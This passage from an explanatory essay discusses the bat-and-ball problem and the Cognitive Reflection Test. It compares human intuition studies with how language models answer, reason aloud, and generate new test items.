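2. The full problem appeared with four possible answers, and the participant had five seconds to choose one.
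3. The participant picked out the memorized pattern from four options.
4. The problem appeared again, and the participant could take as long as necessary to answer.

The memory task made it harder to deliberate during the five seconds. The researchers discarded trials in which the participant missed the deadline or chose the wrong pattern.

Each of the 62 participants received 50 different bat-and-ball problems and 50 control items. Thirty-eight people got most of the bat-and-ball problems wrong throughout, both within the five-second limit and in their final answers. Ten began with wrong answers and then worked out the solution. The other 14 gave a correct final answer from the first problem on, but only five of them were already correct within the five seconds. The other nine corrected a wrong first answer once or twice, and after that they usually gave the correct answer immediately.

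A quick correct answer can therefore come from earlier reflection. It can also come from knowing the answer before the experiment, since 17 of the 62 people said they had seen the original problem and knew its answer. Raoelison and De Neys included them in the reported results, but say that excluding them led to the same conclusions.

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, gave people one set of problems, taught them the solution, and then gave them a second set. They explained without algebra why 10 cents gives the wrong total and 5 cents the right one. Participants typed their answers and had eight seconds for the first one. The table shows the results for people who received the explanation. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

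| Study and stage | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right | Right both times | Share of correct final answers that were right at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, before | 84.9% | 3.2% | 11.9% | 79% |
| Study 1, after | 50.0% | 7.8% | 41.4% | 84% |
| Study 2, before | 85.3% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 48% |
| Study 2, after | 36.3% | 9.9% | 52.0% | 84% |

After the explanation, most people who solved the problems did so at once. Two months later, those who returned still gave a correct quick answer 40 percent of the time.

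People who received the explanation might only have learned to halve the number that came to mind. To test this, Boissin and colleagues used a problem in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. One ball costs 15 cents, but halving the tempting 60 cents gives 30. Correct quick answers to such problems rose by 23 percentage points after the explanation, compared with 6 points in a group that received none, so at least some people had learned more than halving. But the explanation gave them no advantage on widget problems or on a question about overtaking the runner in second place.

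Meyer and Frederick doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. Byrd says the disagreement is about how often and how people answer correctly without reflecting. In Byrd's research, the share of such answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

A quick answer may also involve some calculation. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, an online essay, describes a way to see the solution without formal algebra. Adding the ball's price to the bat's gives 110 cents, and subtracting it gives 100 cents, so the bat costs 105 cents, halfway between the two. Someone who has learned to see the problem this way may need only a few seconds.

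Thinking longer doesn't necessarily correct a wrong answer either. In *When fast is right and slow is wrong*, Beucler and De Neys (2026) report from a large meta-analysis that longer thinking did little to help the people most prone to biased answers.

### What these views predict for models

Each view of the test leads to a different prediction about language models:

| What the test measures | What models should do |
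|---|---|
| A disposition to check | Give more lures when they cannot write out their reasoning |
| Mathematical ability | Improve equally on CRT items and on equally hard problems without lures |
| Partly the quality of first answers | Solve familiar types of item without written reasoning |

The first prediction is only partly correct. Without written steps, ChatGPT-4 gave the lure on 10 percent of items instead of none, but it still solved 88 percent. If it checked those answers, it did so without writing anything down. That is possible, since Hu and Franke found signs that early layers of a model can favor the lure even when its final answer is correct.

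Mathematical ability alone does not explain GPT-3's errors, because davinci-003 halved the number of days in lily-pad problems when it only had to subtract one. Better mathematical ability could still explain much of the later improvement if developers trained the models on many worked math problems. To test this as Attali and Bar-Hillel did with people, researchers would need to give many models both CRT items and equally difficult problems that have no tempting wrong answer.

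The third prediction fits the results best. After only two or three explained problems, people in Boissin and colleagues' study began giving immediate correct answers to similar ones, and a model's training data may contain thousands of explained problems. A person reading an explanation may learn very differently from a model learning to predict text, but the comparison shows that people can also answer correctly without visible checking.

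### Three explanations of the improvement

Hagendorff and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better first answers, which the models probably learned from similar problems in training. This explains the scores on rewritten items well, but the many errors on altered items less well.

Xie and colleagues argue that models mostly match a question to similar ones in their training data and reuse the solution. They compare this to System 1 and think written reasoning does not fundamentally change it. Their main evidence from a reasoning model is that o1-preview usually applied the original items' method to the altered ones. Their small human comparison group did better on the altered Type 2 and Type 3 items than on the originals.

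Matching is a weaker explanation for o1-preview's success on problems with new numbers, because the rule "subtract one day" does not solve them. Xie and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have a built-in tendency to write out equations before solving them, but they could not confirm this. A model that sets up the right equation for new numbers is doing more than repeating an answer, even if it chooses the type of equation based on the wording.

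These two explanations are closer than they first appear. Frederick says System 1 produces the lure, while Xie and colleagues say a similar process produces the correct answer to a familiar problem. Hagendorff and colleagues could agree with Xie and colleagues on this. The remaining question is how much a problem can change before the immediate answer is wrong. Learning was also limited among Boissin and colleagues' participants, who could solve a problem with a second ball but did no better on widget problems.

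A third explanation is that models use written reasoning to check their answers. They might write down 10 cents, notice that the total would be $1.20, and correct the answer. *Illusions of reflection* describes research based on a similar idea, in which models criticize their own answers and try again. Such checking may explain why ChatGPT-4 got some items right only when it could write out its steps. It can't explain most of ChatGPT-4's other correct answers, or those of Jev, which writes no reasoning. It also fits poorly with o1-preview's errors on the altered items, where long reasoning usually failed to expose the wrong method.

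Even when a model writes the wrong answer and then corrects it, it may be either checking its answer or reproducing a familiar explanation, since published explanations of the bat-and-ball problem usually go through the wrong answer first. *Illusions of reflection* also cites earlier studies in which models answered correctly but their explanations omitted or contradicted what had determined the answer.

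Byrd and Sirota found that thinking aloud did not significantly change people's scores, so people seem to be voicing thoughts they would have had anyway. Writing out steps did change davinci-003's answers, so a model's written steps can help produce its answer even if they don't faithfully record how the model reached it.

### Do lures lead to longer reasoning?

If reasoning models check tempting answers, they might write more on items with a tempting wrong answer than on matched control items without one. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* uses such pairs to compare people's error rates and response times. The CRT studies described so far mostly compare models' final answers, so they don't show whether models write more on the tempting items.

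A difference in length would also be hard to interpret. A bat-and-ball problem takes one more step than its control item, so a model might write more about it for that reason alone.

*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* includes a problem that matches the original better. A centered piece of text is 100 columns wide, or 110 columns with its margins, and the question is how wide one margin is. The answer is (110 − 100)/2 = 5, the same calculation as for the ball, but having two margins makes it obvious that the difference must be halved. If a model consistently wrote more about the bat and ball than about the margins, the tempting wrong answer would be a more plausible cause of the extra text. A reader would still have to check whether that text tested the tempting answer or merely repeated the question.

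### Inventing new test items

*Illusions of reflection*, from October 2025, tested whether eight models could notice and correct their own mistakes on a more open task. Each model had to produce four CRT items at a time. Every item needed a tempting wrong answer, a single correct answer, clear wording and little mathematics, and could not copy a published CRT item. The models had to invent the items in half of the 64 sessions, and in the other half find existing trick questions that were not already in a CRT.

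When an item failed, the researchers asked the model to explain the failure and write advice for itself, then had it try again. They tested three forms of advice (an explanation, keywords and step-by-step instructions) and a retry with no advice. On the first attempt, 59 of the models' 256 items were valid (23 percent). After the retries, the average was 44 percent.

| Model | Valid at first | Valid after retries |
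|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 21.9% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 25.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.1% | 51.6% |
| o3 | 25.0% | 48.4% |
| o4-mini | 28.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0% | 52.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.5% | 30.5% |

The first five are reasoning models, but they improved no more than the other three. In the table, both groups gained about 22 percentage points on average. The paper's separate comparison of the two groups reports much smaller gains, 3.6 points for reasoning models and 11.1 for the others. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, but neither set shows an advantage for reasoning models.

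Much of the improvement could come simply from having another attempt. If a share p of items is valid at first and each failed item has the same chance on a second try, the final share will be

p + (1 − p)p.

With p = 0.23, this gives 41 percent, close to the actual 44 percent, but the results differ between the two tasks. When the models invented items, 28 percent were valid after the retries, slightly below the 31 percent expected from new attempts alone. When they searched for existing questions, 60 percent were valid, compared with an expected 49 percent. This suggests that reflection helped mainly with the search task, though the calculation is rough because items that failed once may be harder to replace.

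The models also repeated their mistakes. When a retry failed, the model made the same type of mistake as before 85 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent expected by chance. In one search session, o4-mini chose the lily-pad problem and wrote that it was not part of CRT tests. When asked to reflect, it repeated the claim and chose the problem again.

The scoring may have made the models look worse than they were. Three language models judged each item, and an item failed if any of them found a fault. If each judge independently rejected 10 percent of valid items, 27 percent of them would fail (1 − 0.9³). Two students checked a fifth of the items, and their final judgments agreed only moderately with the model judges' (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

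The task also measures skill at writing test items, which people find difficult too. One published item that Attali and Bar-Hillel used, about the prices of soup and salad, did not work as intended because another wrong answer was more common than the lure. *Illusions of reflection* has no human comparison group, so the low success rates don't show that models reflect less than people do.

The copied items are better evidence of a failure to check. A model doesn't have to be good at writing puzzles to avoid reusing the lily-pad problem, and the researchers note that models can list the original CRT items when asked. O4-mini had probably learned that the problem was part of the test, but it didn't use that information when choosing an item. Checking whether an item is already in the test is still different from checking an answer to the bat-and-ball problem, where the model only has to compare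 its answer with two numbers in the question.
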